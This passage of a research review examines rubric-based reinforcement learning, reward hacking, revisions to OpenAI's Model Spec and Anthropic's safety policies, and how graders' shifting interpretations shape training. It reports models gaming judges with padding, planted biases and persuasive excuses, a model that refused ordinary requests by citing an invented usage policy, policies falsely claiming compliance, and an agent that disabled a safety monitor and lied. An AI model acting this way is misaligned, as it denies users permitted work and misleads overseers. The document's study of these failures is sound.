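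Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and report improvements of up to 8% over fixed human-written rubrics. Ding and colleagues report a larger difference on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench's medical conversations. A four-billion-parameter model scored 36.6% of the available points when trained with EvoRubrics, compared with 27.8% when trained on the fixed reference rubrics. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 42.3% with EvoRubrics and 38.3% with the fixed rubrics.

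The generator's continued learning may not explain all of that gain. When Ding and colleagues stopped the generator from learning, the policy still did better than with the reference rubrics, though worse than with the full method. Averaging scores across several rubrics may have helped by making the reward less noisy. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so chance could also account for some of the difference.

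OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu's method both beat fixed rubrics in their developers' tests, but not when rival teams tested them. In Ding and colleagues' tests, the smaller model's score fell from 22.5% of the points before any training to 8.0% after training with OnlineRubrics. The larger model did about as well with OnlineRubrics as with the fixed rubrics (37.7% against 38.3%). Tian and colleagues adapted DR Tulu's method to writing video scripts, where it scored 70.4, compared with 72.0 for a fixed rubric for each prompt and 75.8 for their own method, RARE. DR Tulu's method may have been at a disadvantage because it was designed for research with web searches. Developers also usually tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's.

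RARE's experiment is stronger than most because it averages four training runs. Replacement criteria aimed at flaws worked better than criteria aimed at good qualities, by 75.8 to 74.0. This probably reflects the content of the criteria rather than the use of penalties, because rewards and penalties are arithmetically equivalent here. In the four-rollout example, five points for avoiding padding would produce the same advantages as the five-point penalty after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. One weakness is that GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement criteria and graded the final scripts, so the policy may have learned to produce what GPT-5.4 scores highly. However, people who compared scripts without knowing their source also favoured RARE.

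AMARIS provides the best test of whether a rubric has to keep changing or just has to be good. Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained the same model in four ways. The first used AMARIS's initial rubric throughout, the second revised the rubric without using the record of earlier steps, the third used the final rubric from an AMARIS run throughout, and the fourth used AMARIS as designed:

| Benchmark | Initial rubric, fixed | Revised without memory | Final rubric, fixed | AMARIS |
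|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 38.9 | 39.1 | 40.9 | 41.2 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 33.7 | 33.9 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 80.6 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 81.6 |
| InfoBench (instructions) | 85.1 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 35.2 | 35.3 | 36.1 | 36.3 |
| WritingBench | 57.1 | 57.4 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

AMARIS improved scores by an average of 1.7 points over its initial rubric, and a new run with its final rubric frozen from the start kept about 86% of that gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from having better criteria. Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to matching the criteria to each stage of training, but it is at most 0.4 points on any benchmark and could be chance. Developing the final rubric still took a full training run in which models read the policy's outputs. A team could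 likewise develop its criteria in a trial run, then freeze them for the real one.

AMARIS also tests whether it helps to score rollouts with the new criteria they prompted. By default, new criteria apply only to later rollouts. In an alternative version, scoring waits until the system has updated the rubric from the current step's rollouts. This version did better than the default on five of the seven benchmarks and worse on two, but the differences were at most 0.4 points, which is less than the ordinary variation between repeated tests of the same model. Waiting also increased the training time from about 80 hours to 146. At least in AMARIS, then, applying new criteria only to later rollouts lowered benchmark scores little, if at all.

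RubricArmor's results also suggest that much of the work of improving rubrics can be done before training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used rubrics for 2,000 real user queries to train three models, and RubricArmor led four other ways of writing rubrics in 13 of 15 comparisons. In a separate test, its rubrics favoured the better of two responses 77.1% of the time. This fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws without writing a flawed response, which suggests that concrete examples matter. But the study didn't compare RubricArmor with rubrics that change during training.

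There is also some evidence that fixed rubrics become outdated. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) used rubrics to improve an agent's harness, the software around the model, without changing the model. With a fixed rubric, the gap between the agent's performance on the tasks used for improvement and its performance on unseen tasks grew in later rounds. The rubric also covered fewer and fewer of the agent's current failures. A changing rubric reduced both problems.

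### Detecting reward hacking

A rising reward can mean that a policy is improving or that it is learning to exploit its judge, so Yang, Guo and colleagues added a stronger judge that wasn't used in training. Every 20 steps, they gave the policy questions from a separate benchmark and had both judges grade the answers. If the training judge's scores kept rising while the stronger judge's scores fell, they treated this as a sign of reward hacking. A judge that is too generous by a constant amount can't produce that pattern, but a judge whose errors change along with the policy could.

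With a fixed medical rubric, the score given by the stronger judge on HealthBench Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The score given by the training judge kept rising, to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 points to 44. On a science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, many answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists that met criteria about structure but added little content.

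Dropout, which left out about half the criteria, reduced the decline. Between steps 400 and 600, the eight-billion-parameter model's average score from the stronger judge was 30.1% with dropout and 28.2% without it in medicine, and 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without it in science. The peak scores were much closer, at 31.5% and 31.2% in medicine and 69.8% and 67.5% in science, so a team that checked its model with a stronger judge and stopped at the peak would have gained much less from dropout.

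The same study tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary most across rollouts. Its average medical score late in training was 27.0%, lower than the 28.2% with no intervention. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that the criteria with the most variation may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit. If so, the same problem could affect DR Tulu, which keeps the criteria with the most variation, and EvoRubrics, which rewards its generator for producing variation. But the POW3R result may not apply to those systems, because they also write new criteria, while POW3R only reweights existing ones.

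A stronger judge that also uses a rubric can still miss problems the rubric doesn't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates cases where the judge credits a response for something it didn't do from cases where the rubric leaves out something important. Better judges reduced the first problem but not the second. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. *Checking the Checkers* cites a case in which a strong judge supervised the training and judges without the rubric still preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. This is a strong argument for adding criteria, since neither dropout nor a better judge can supply a missing requirement.

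The other systems have less direct ways of detecting reward hacking. AMARIS uses a language model to look for signs of it in each rollout and report its evidence and confidence, but that model can make mistakes. For RubricArmor, the indirect evidence is that its advantage held up when the evaluation controlled for length and formatting, which policies often inflate to earn reward. To test detectors properly, researchers need to know what the policy is exploiting, so *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in the judge. *Checking the Checkers* reports that policies began to exploit six of eight such biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

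### Are the gains measured on fixed criteria?

Researchers mostly use fixed criteria to measure the benefits of changing rubrics. DR Tulu, EvoRubrics and AMARIS used outside benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, whose multiple-choice answers need no rubric. Rezaei and colleagues also tested OnlineRubrics on held-out prompts with human-written rubrics, excluding the criteria their system generated. Tian and colleagues used the same twelve measures for all their scripts. The reported gains therefore don't come simply from grading each model on the criteria the system wrote for it.

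Fixed criteria don't remove every advantage a policy may gain from training. Ding and colleagues used the same judge for training and evaluation, so their policy may have learned to produce what that judge scores highly. Shao and colleagues used different judges and found that the models with the highest training reward didn't always do best on the benchmarks. They suspect this was partly because the criteria and judges differed between training and testing. Rewards are also hard to compare when the rubric changes, because 0.7 under a strict rubric may represent better work than 0.8 under an earlier, easier one.

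These papers show little about how the largest AI companies train their models. Their experiments used models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. RARE comes closest to industrial practice, since some of its researchers work in Alibaba's Qwen business unit, but it describes an experiment on a small model rather than how Alibaba trains its products. OpenAI's account of how it revises its Model Spec doesn't cover whether, or how often, its staff rewrite reward rubrics during a training run.

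## How often do AI companies rewrite the rules they judge their models by?

OpenAI has published at least seven versions of its Model Spec since May 2024, or about one revision every five months. Anthropic has published three main versions of its constitution since December 2022. One sentence in such a document can shape many rubrics and tests, so a small revision can change the grades of many responses. Outsiders rarely see the reward rubrics that companies use in training, but they can compare the published versions of these documents and check their dates.

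### Seven versions of the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four of the revisions, and OpenAI announced the other two in blog posts.

| Version | Main changes | Reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First version, with objectives, rules and default behaviours | |
| 12 February 2025 | New structure built on a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users; more freedom to discuss controversial topics; a full list of reasons to refuse | Outside feedback, research and experience with users |
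| 12 September 2025 | A separate top level for rules that nobody can override in a conversation; principles for agents; a more helpful style of refusal | The release of ChatGPT Agent; public input |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania; a section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance; some authority for the output of tools | Users' well-being; complex interactions |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | To codify how OpenAI builds products for teenagers |
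| 18 August 2026 | Clearer rules on relationships with teenagers and on false premises; a section on capabilities and limits; removal of advice for older models | Some guidance was outdated |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values; guidance on oversight, memory and context; removal of most style guidance | Models are more capable and their actions have larger consequences |

The count of seven is a minimum, because OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), its announcement of the February 2025 version, that it would no longer write a blog post about every update. OpenAI archives the released versions in a public code repository, starting with the February 2025 version, which it counts as the second release. Three of the announced revisions came within 97 days in late 2025, and then none came for eight months. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*,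 a collection of the company's announcements, lists no further revision between 29 October and 24 November 2026.

Hardly any of these changes correct errors. Many are clarifications. The October 2025 version, for example, made clear that a model may sometimes act on instructions it finds in a tool's output, if doing so fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. Other changes raise or lower the standard, such as the February 2025 decision that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion.

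Several small edits can also add up to a new standard. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, the 2024 defaults included assuming an objective point of view and not trying to change anyone's mind. The February 2025 version kept objectivity as the default but also called for critical feedback when appropriate. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the October 2026 version lets the model take a side when a user asks it to. A response that argues for one side of a dispute can therefore comply with the current text, even though it would have fitted the 2024 defaults poorly.

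### What prompted the changes

New products and abilities explain several of the revisions. OpenAI added the principles for agents after it released ChatGPT Agent, which can take actions such as filling in forms on websites. They require agents to stay within the scope the user has agreed to and to avoid irreversible side effects where they can. The August 2026 version dropped guidance written for models that didn't yet reason before answering. This probably included the advice to show their working before answering a hard calculation, since OpenAI had explained in March that its newer models learn to do this in training. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives a similar reason for the October 2026 version, which is that more capable models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

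The October 2025 revision looks more like a response to how people were using the models and how the models replied. It extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, and added examples in which the model acknowledges a user's feelings without endorsing a false belief. But OpenAI had already updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October, 24 days before it published the new text, to recognise distress better and direct people to help. The December revision also followed existing practice, since OpenAI described it as codifying principles that already guided its products for teenagers. Changes to the public text therefore don't always come before changes to the models, although the staff who trained the models may have been working from an internal draft.

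After the best-known failure of this period, OpenAI changed the model but not the spec. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o meant to make it more proactive and better at steering conversations towards productive outcomes. Four days later, OpenAI withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, agreeing with users too readily. The February spec already called for critical feedback, so the company did not need a new rule to recognise the fault. The spec's next revision in the release notes came more than four months later.

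Under the October 2026 version, a model still shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. On the day that version appeared, OpenAI changed GPT-6 to flatter users less, but mostly for people who don't pay. It didn't change the main GPT-6 model on two of the paid plans.

The release notes rarely link an edit to an incident or score. Readers can see that a revision followed a product launch or a public failure, but they usually can't tell whether the company changed a rule because a model kept breaking it.

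### Anthropic's constitution

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first constitution, a set of 16 short principles about avoiding harm, as part of a research method. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a principle drawn at random. In the second, a model used the principles to choose the better of two answers, and its choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. In May 2023, Anthropic published a longer list of principles for Claude, which drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

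The January 2026 version is a different kind of document, which Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes as an explanation of the context in which Claude operates and the kind of entity the company would like Claude to be. The document gives reasons for its requirements, which should help a model or a grader in cases the text doesn't mention. A long explanation leaves a grader less room to decide what harm means than a short principle such as "choose the less harmful answer", but it also contains more passages that two graders can weigh differently.

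OpenAI writes its spec mainly for people, including its own staff, while Anthropic writes its constitution mainly for Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that several Claude models contributed to the text. Those models helped write the standard for their successors, and perhaps for themselves. Employees also comment on policies that apply to them, but the managers who decide can ask what an employee stands to gain. It is harder to tell whether a model's suggestions favour behaviour it already shows.

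Anthropic has revised its public text less often than OpenAI, but its standards in training haven't necessarily been steadier. The company calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to keep its other guidance consistent with it, but that guidance can change while the constitution stays the same. Anthropic wrote the constitution for the Claude models it offers to the general public, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

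### Can a model break a rule that its developer may rewrite?

When a model's behavior doesn't match the spec, OpenAI may rewrite the spec instead of retraining the model. One objection is that if the company can change the spec to fit the behavior, the model may never fail it. OpenAI has to make every change explicit, and it also describes an internal check. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Those departments include the product teams, which have their own interest in what the rules allow.

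The October 2026 revision is a good test of the objection. Constantin reports that a week before it appeared, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had disabled a safety monitor and later lied about it. The revision weakened a principle that bears on such conduct, the one on controlling and communicating side effects. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds that this principle moved from the top level, which nobody can override, to a level that users can override with an explicit instruction.

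An agent that removed a monitor and lied about it would violate the new text too. A new section requires models to support oversight and correction, and the text forbids them to get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. Another top-level rule requires the model to treat its side effects as real even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz regrets the demotion but reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that the demotion made no practical difference because of what users could already do. A revision this large also probably began well before the incident.

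The objection has more force for the October version's removal of the sections headed "Love humanity" and "Be curious". OpenAI classed the removals as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz argues that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. With "Be curious" gone, graders can no longer use it to fault a model for showing no curiosity about a user's problem, as they could under the August version. Nobody has shown that OpenAI removed the sections because its models did badly on them, but the effect on a compliance score would be the same whatever the reason.

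For example, suppose a model complies on 519 of 596 test prompts, or 87%. Sixty of the prompts concern style, and the model complies on 45 of those. If the developer drops all 60, the model's compliance rate rises by 1.4 percentage points to 88.4% (474 of 536), even though its outputs haven't changed.

Publication helped outsiders find these changes. OpenAI recorded in its change log that side effects became a user-level principle, but mentioned only revised guidance on side effects in the shorter release note. Mowshowitz published a comparison within five days. But such scrutiny requires someone willing to compare two long documents, and it can't cover OpenAI's unpublished policies or how its graders interpret a clause.

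Hard examples would leave graders less room for interpretation. OpenAI's Model Spec includes sample prompts with good and bad responses to show where the boundaries lie. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, argues that many of the examples assume the most convenient circumstances. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of the October 2026 version, saying that in many of the new examples, several principles support the same answer. Such examples give graders little guidance on cases where those principles conflict, so graders have to decide those cases after reading the response.

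The objection is weaker when critics use the version that was in force at the time. A later edit can't change what the text required on the day a model acted, and anyone can look that up in OpenAI's archive. OpenAI can still explain mismatches between the spec and its models' behavior, because it aims to write the spec up to three months ahead of its models and admits that they don't yet fully follow it. But those three months also serve as a rough deadline, so if a model still breaks a rule after six months, OpenAI can't easily say it's because the rule is new.

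### Measuring compliance with the spec

OpenAI has tried to measure how far its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test 225 clauses from every policy section. Each prompt has a short rubric that states what compliance means in that case. In one prompt, a developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user then asks for three. A single haiku passes and anything else fails.

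The grader is GPT-5 Thinking. It receives the whole spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the response from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the median decides the result. A median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant, so scores of 5, 5, 5, 6 and 7 add up to a failure. The results were:

| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
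| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe took several steps that resemble freezing the criteria. Researchers reviewed every prompt and rubric by hand. They also wrote hypothetical responses, had people label each one as compliant or not, and checked whether grading with the rubric gave the same verdict. When it didn't, they checked the rubric, the grader's reading of it and the human label for the mistake. A team can use this method to fix its criteria before it reads the actual responses from the models it is evaluating.

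The comparison between old and new models is less fair, because all of them are graded against the same text. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the updates to it in OpenAI's release notes end a year later, so it could not have been trained on the later rules on emotional reliance or teenage users. OpenAI had already acknowledged this bias in February 2025, when it compared its newest models with its best system from the previous May. Neither that comparison nor the one by Guo and Wolfe separates the effect of the newer text from real progress.

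The newer text appears to explain only part of the difference. GPT-5 Thinking beats GPT-4o by 17 points, or about 101 prompts, but it dates from August 2025, so it also predates the revisions of September, October and December, which put both models at a disadvantage. The widest gap, almost 30 points, is in the section on doing the best work, which covers accuracy and other basic competence. A stronger model would do better there under any version of the spec.

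GPT-5.4 Thinking finished two points behind GPT-5 Thinking. If familiarity with the latest text mattered most, it should have come first, since OpenAI released it in March 2026. With 596 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 or 1.4 points, so the difference could be chance. It could also come from the grader, because GPT-5 Thinking graded its own responses. GPT-5 also helped write the prompts and rubrics. A model that misreads a clause when it answers may make the same mistake when it grades, and the rubrics prevent this only where they specify the correct reading.

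Two changes to the method would separate these effects. OpenAI could use its archive to grade each model against both the current text and the version in force when the model came out. It could also repeat the grading with a judge from another company. Guo and Wolfe don't report either comparison. They warn against taking the absolute percentages too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur. The prompt set also leaves out images, agents and adversarial users for now. They plan to revise the set along with the spec, so future scores won't be directly comparable with these unless OpenAI reruns the older models.

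### When graders disagree about what the spec requires

Frozen criteria still give unstable results if competent graders read them differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They reasoned that where models trained on similar principles respond very differently, the principles may be contradictory or vague.

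On requests where the responses differed most, all five OpenAI models tested broke OpenAI's spec 5 to 13 times as often as on other requests. Three language models then judged whether responses complied with the spec. Their agreement was only 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some disagreements arose because the judges interpreted the same clause differently.

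The requests were deliberately difficult, so graders would probably agree more often about ordinary conversations like those in Model Spec Evals. But revisions usually concern difficult cases. If three judges can't agree whether a response broke the old rules, nobody can say with confidence whether the new rules allow something the old ones prohibited.

The rubrics in Model Spec Evals reduce this problem by fixing one reading of the spec in advance. Guo and Wolfe say the spec should be enough in theory, but the rubrics make grading more accurate in practice. The resulting score measures compliance with the spec as OpenAI's researchers understand it, and an outsider who reads a clause differently could get a different score.

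### Did safety thresholds change before or after the results?

Companies also set criteria for when a model has become dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, defines capability thresholds, such as being able to substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. Changing the thresholds or the required safeguards after testing could allow the release of a model that didn't meet the original requirements.

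In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard shortly before applying it for the first time. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May, kept the capability threshold for the third safety level but changed the security standard that came with it. The standard no longer had to protect a model against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to the systems that process its weights. It had already excluded insiders working for a foreign state, and it still covered basic insider threats. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third safety level as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The company must have had most of its test results by 14 May, so it knew when it narrowed the standard that it might soon have to meet it.

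The February 2026 revision went further and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, the world could end up less safe. That argument depends on what competitors do and would apply whatever Anthropic's own tests showed. The revision still changed the standard, because outsiders could previously have accused Anthropic of breaking a promise if it continued without the required safeguards. A developer that watches its models improve also has a fair idea of which commitments will soon become hard to keep.

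The current policy has a public roadmap of safety goals, and Anthropic archives a goal's old wording when it completes or changes that goal. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves a goal set on 19 February 2026, which was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) by January 2027. The method had to match the "current collective abilities" of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October.

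The archive lets readers compare the goal with the test Anthropic used. The goal concerned safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. For the test, the company compared its automated system with bug bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Because the bounties ran after February, "current" came to mean the participants at the time of the test. That may be a sensible reading, and newer participants could have been harder to match. But the February text didn't specify the dates, and under it the company would judge in its own report whose findings were more substantial overall.

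A dispute in November 2026 was over whether Anthropic had reached a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. On 5 November, the evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report.

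Five days after the assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The policy applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. Anthropic relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models, so it did not have to agree that METR's estimate already showed the threshold had been crossed.

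Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold it might have continued to deny, which is the reverse of moving a standard to escape it. The two routes still matter to anyone checking the earlier denials, because a measured speed-up has a date that METR could compare with the August report, while an expectation exists only when the company says it does. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate, so outsiders can't work out when the threshold was first met.

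## What do models learn when graders reinterpret the rules afterwards?

In reinforcement learning, the policy receives a number for each rollout, without the grader's reasons. Two graders who give the same verdicts on the same rollouts train the policy identically, even if they use different rules or one of them decided what a rule meant only after reading the answer. A reinterpretation therefore affects what the policy learns only through the verdicts it changes.

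A model can learn a rule that nobody wrote down. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a grader that failed any correct answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to repeat English words in a way that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

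Suppose the written rule requires a source for every claim. A faithful grader gives 1 to answers that follow the rule and 0 to answers that don't. A grader who reconsiders the rule after reading each answer might change verdicts at random, always shift them in the same direction, or be swayed by well-argued answers. These three behaviors affect the policy very differently.

### Random changes of mind

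If the grader's changes of mind are random, each verdict flips with some probability r. An answer that obeys the rule then scores 1 − r on average and one that breaks it scores r, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2r. When r is 0.2, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and the gap is 0.6. Obeying still scores higher, so the policy should still learn the rule, only more slowly. The gap reaches zero when r is 0.5, and above that the policy learns to break the rule.

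Graders don't usually pass rule-breaking answers and fail compliant ones at the same rate. The gap is the share of compliant answers that pass minus the share of rule-breaking answers that pass, so a grader who excuses 30% of violations and fails 10% of compliant answers leaves a gap of 0.6. According to the mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors mainly affect the speed of learning as long as the gap stays above zero. But undeserved passes seem to do more damage than undeserved failures. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment with a gap of 0.3 in which a programming model scored 14.6 when most errors were passes and 16.0 when most were failures, compared with 20.8 under accurate grading.

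Random flips also weaken the training signal more once most rollouts obey the rule, because GRPO divides advantages by their standard deviation, which the flips then increase. In a large group where half the rollouts obey, flipping 20% of verdicts reduces the advantage gap between obeying and violating rollouts to 60% of its original size. Where 90% obey, the gap falls to 41%. Training with randomly flipped verdicts may therefore teach most of a rule quite well but have trouble removing the last few violations.

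Some models learn well even when many of their rewards are wrong. In another experiment from the same survey, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of maths problems rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the grader reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. With accurate rewards it reached 75.9%. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when the grader reversed 30%, although the gap of 0.4 should only have slowed learning.

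It may also matter whether a grader reinterprets a rule for a whole question or for individual answers. Reversing every reward on up to 15% of programming questions left the best score within two points of normal, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. If this holds for reinterpretation, a grader who applies the same interpretation to all of a question's rollouts will do less harm than one who decides answer by answer.

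In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on pure noise by rewarding each response with 50% probability, regardless of its content. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, even though correct and incorrect responses were equally likely to be rewarded, which should have taught the policy nothing. It gained 29.1 points when the rewards were correct, and 24.1 points when only responses matching a wrong answer were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the random and wrong-answer rewards or got worse.

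The gains probably came from what Qwen could already do. Before training, 65% of its solutions included Python code, which it wrote without running. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share with code to about 90% or more under every spurious reward. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits how far each update can move the policy and can strengthen existing behavior even when the rewards contain no information. Other researchers suspect that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains also largely vanished on problems from a newer competition.

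This experiment bears on the question only indirectly, because nobody reinterpreted a rule in it. But it means that a model can improve under a grader with shifting standards without learning anything from the grader.

### Always bending the rule the same way

Most people who reinterpret a rule shift it in a consistent direction, like the participants in the criteria drift study who relaxed "all" to "most". If the grader consistently passes answers that give sources for most of their claims, those answers earn 1, the same as fully sourced ones. Finding the last few sources then adds no reward, and if it takes space or risks some other mistake, the policy will stop doing it, because it learns the rule as the grader applies it. If the grader failed every fully sourced answer and passed the others, the reward gap between fully and mostly sourced answers would be −1, and the policy would learn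 to leave sources out.

Egashira and colleagues tested something close to the first of these cases by having the grader accept sums that were nearly right. By about step 50, almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass, and the policy stopped improving well short of the accuracy it reached with a strict grader. They then had the grader accept near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. These one-sided graders made fewer mistakes at the start, but the policy ended up worse, probably because they pushed it to overestimate or underestimate. Counting each grader's errors before training would have misidentified the safer one.

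A policy can also learn individual wrong verdicts. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers in a training key with the model's own most common wrong answer. Test results mostly stayed close to normal with up to 30% of the key wrong. But on one set of maths problems, Llama earned nearly the same training reward no matter how much of the key was wrong, which suggests it learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones.

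Lenient grading does less harm if the model never learns to exploit it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained pairs of copies of a small programming model on the same 250 tasks, with the same random seeds and computing budget. One copy in each pair was rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and counted any disadvantage below 1.5 points as acceptable.

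After 400 steps, the copies trained with the larger set of tests were ahead by only 0.20 points on new tasks, with a plausible upper limit of 0.75. The original tests had still inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and about 48% of the 2,821 undeserved passes went to programs with real bugs. But the share of undeserved passes didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes, so the policy seems to have collected these rewards by accident.

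Zhang's experiment is the closest in design to a study of reinterpretation, because the two copies differed only in how their work was graded. But both sets of tests were fixed before training began, and persuasion can't change a test's result. The results also come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs.

### When an excuse can earn the reward

A grader who listens to arguments about what a rule means gives the policy another way to earn the reward. Suppose the rule requires claims to have sources, and an answer earns 1 if the grader decides that it complies and 0 otherwise. If the policy tries to find a source and succeeds 80% of the time, it earns 0.8 on average. It can instead write that its claim is common knowledge and needs no source. This excuse earns more than trying to comply if the grader accepts it more than 80% of the time.

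On harder tasks, a grader doesn't have to accept excuses as often for them to get more reward than honest attempts. If honest attempts succeed only 30% of the time, excuses get more reward on average once the grader accepts more than 30% of them. A policy is therefore most likely to learn persuasion on the tasks it does worst.

The policy can also add an excuse to an honest attempt. If the grader accepts the excuse for half of the failures, the average reward rises from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. An excuse that carries no penalty is worth adding even if the grader usually rejects it. Excuses also weaken the incentive to comply. In this example, a failed attempt earns 0.5 on average instead of 0, which halves the gap in reward between success and failure.

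Egashira and colleagues studied a crude version of persuasion, in which the grader passed any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", OLMo put it at the start of its answers and mostly went on reasoning correctly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under accurate grading. When the word was "python", the model wrote code-like text with made-up results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model didn't learn to exploit a word that worked only half the time. *Checking the Checkers* attributes this to the answers containing that word not being good enough, by the true standard, compared with the rest.

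In some experiments, models have learned to make claims about the rules. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a small judge and checked the results with a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b. After 700 to 1,000 steps, the larger judge's scores began to rise quickly. The trained model had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a usage policy that prohibited them, and then praise its own refusal. When a user asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, it cited a made-up ban on writing essays.

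The policy did this consistently in more than 100 answers that the researchers read. They rewrote the larger judge's instructions to target the trick, but the trick still worked. On a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose the policy's creative writing over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. In a second version of the experiment, where a judge compared two answers, the policy added requirements to the user's request, and its own answer already met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own.

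These judges changed their interpretation of the rules after reading an answer, and training rewarded the answers that caused the change. Liu and colleagues' result is therefore the best evidence that persuading a judge can raise a model's score, although policies trained from two other models didn't do as well on the public benchmark. The judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

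Milder forms of the habit depend on the grader. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counted how often policies ended a response with a summary or self-assessment. A policy trained with one rubric-based reward did so in 133 of 541 responses, compared with 10 before training. Of those 133 endings, 56 claimed that the response had followed the instructions, compared with 1 before training. The trained policy broke 63% of the rules about capital letters. Training with a different rubric-based reward produced only 17 such endings, one of which claimed that the response had followed the instructions.

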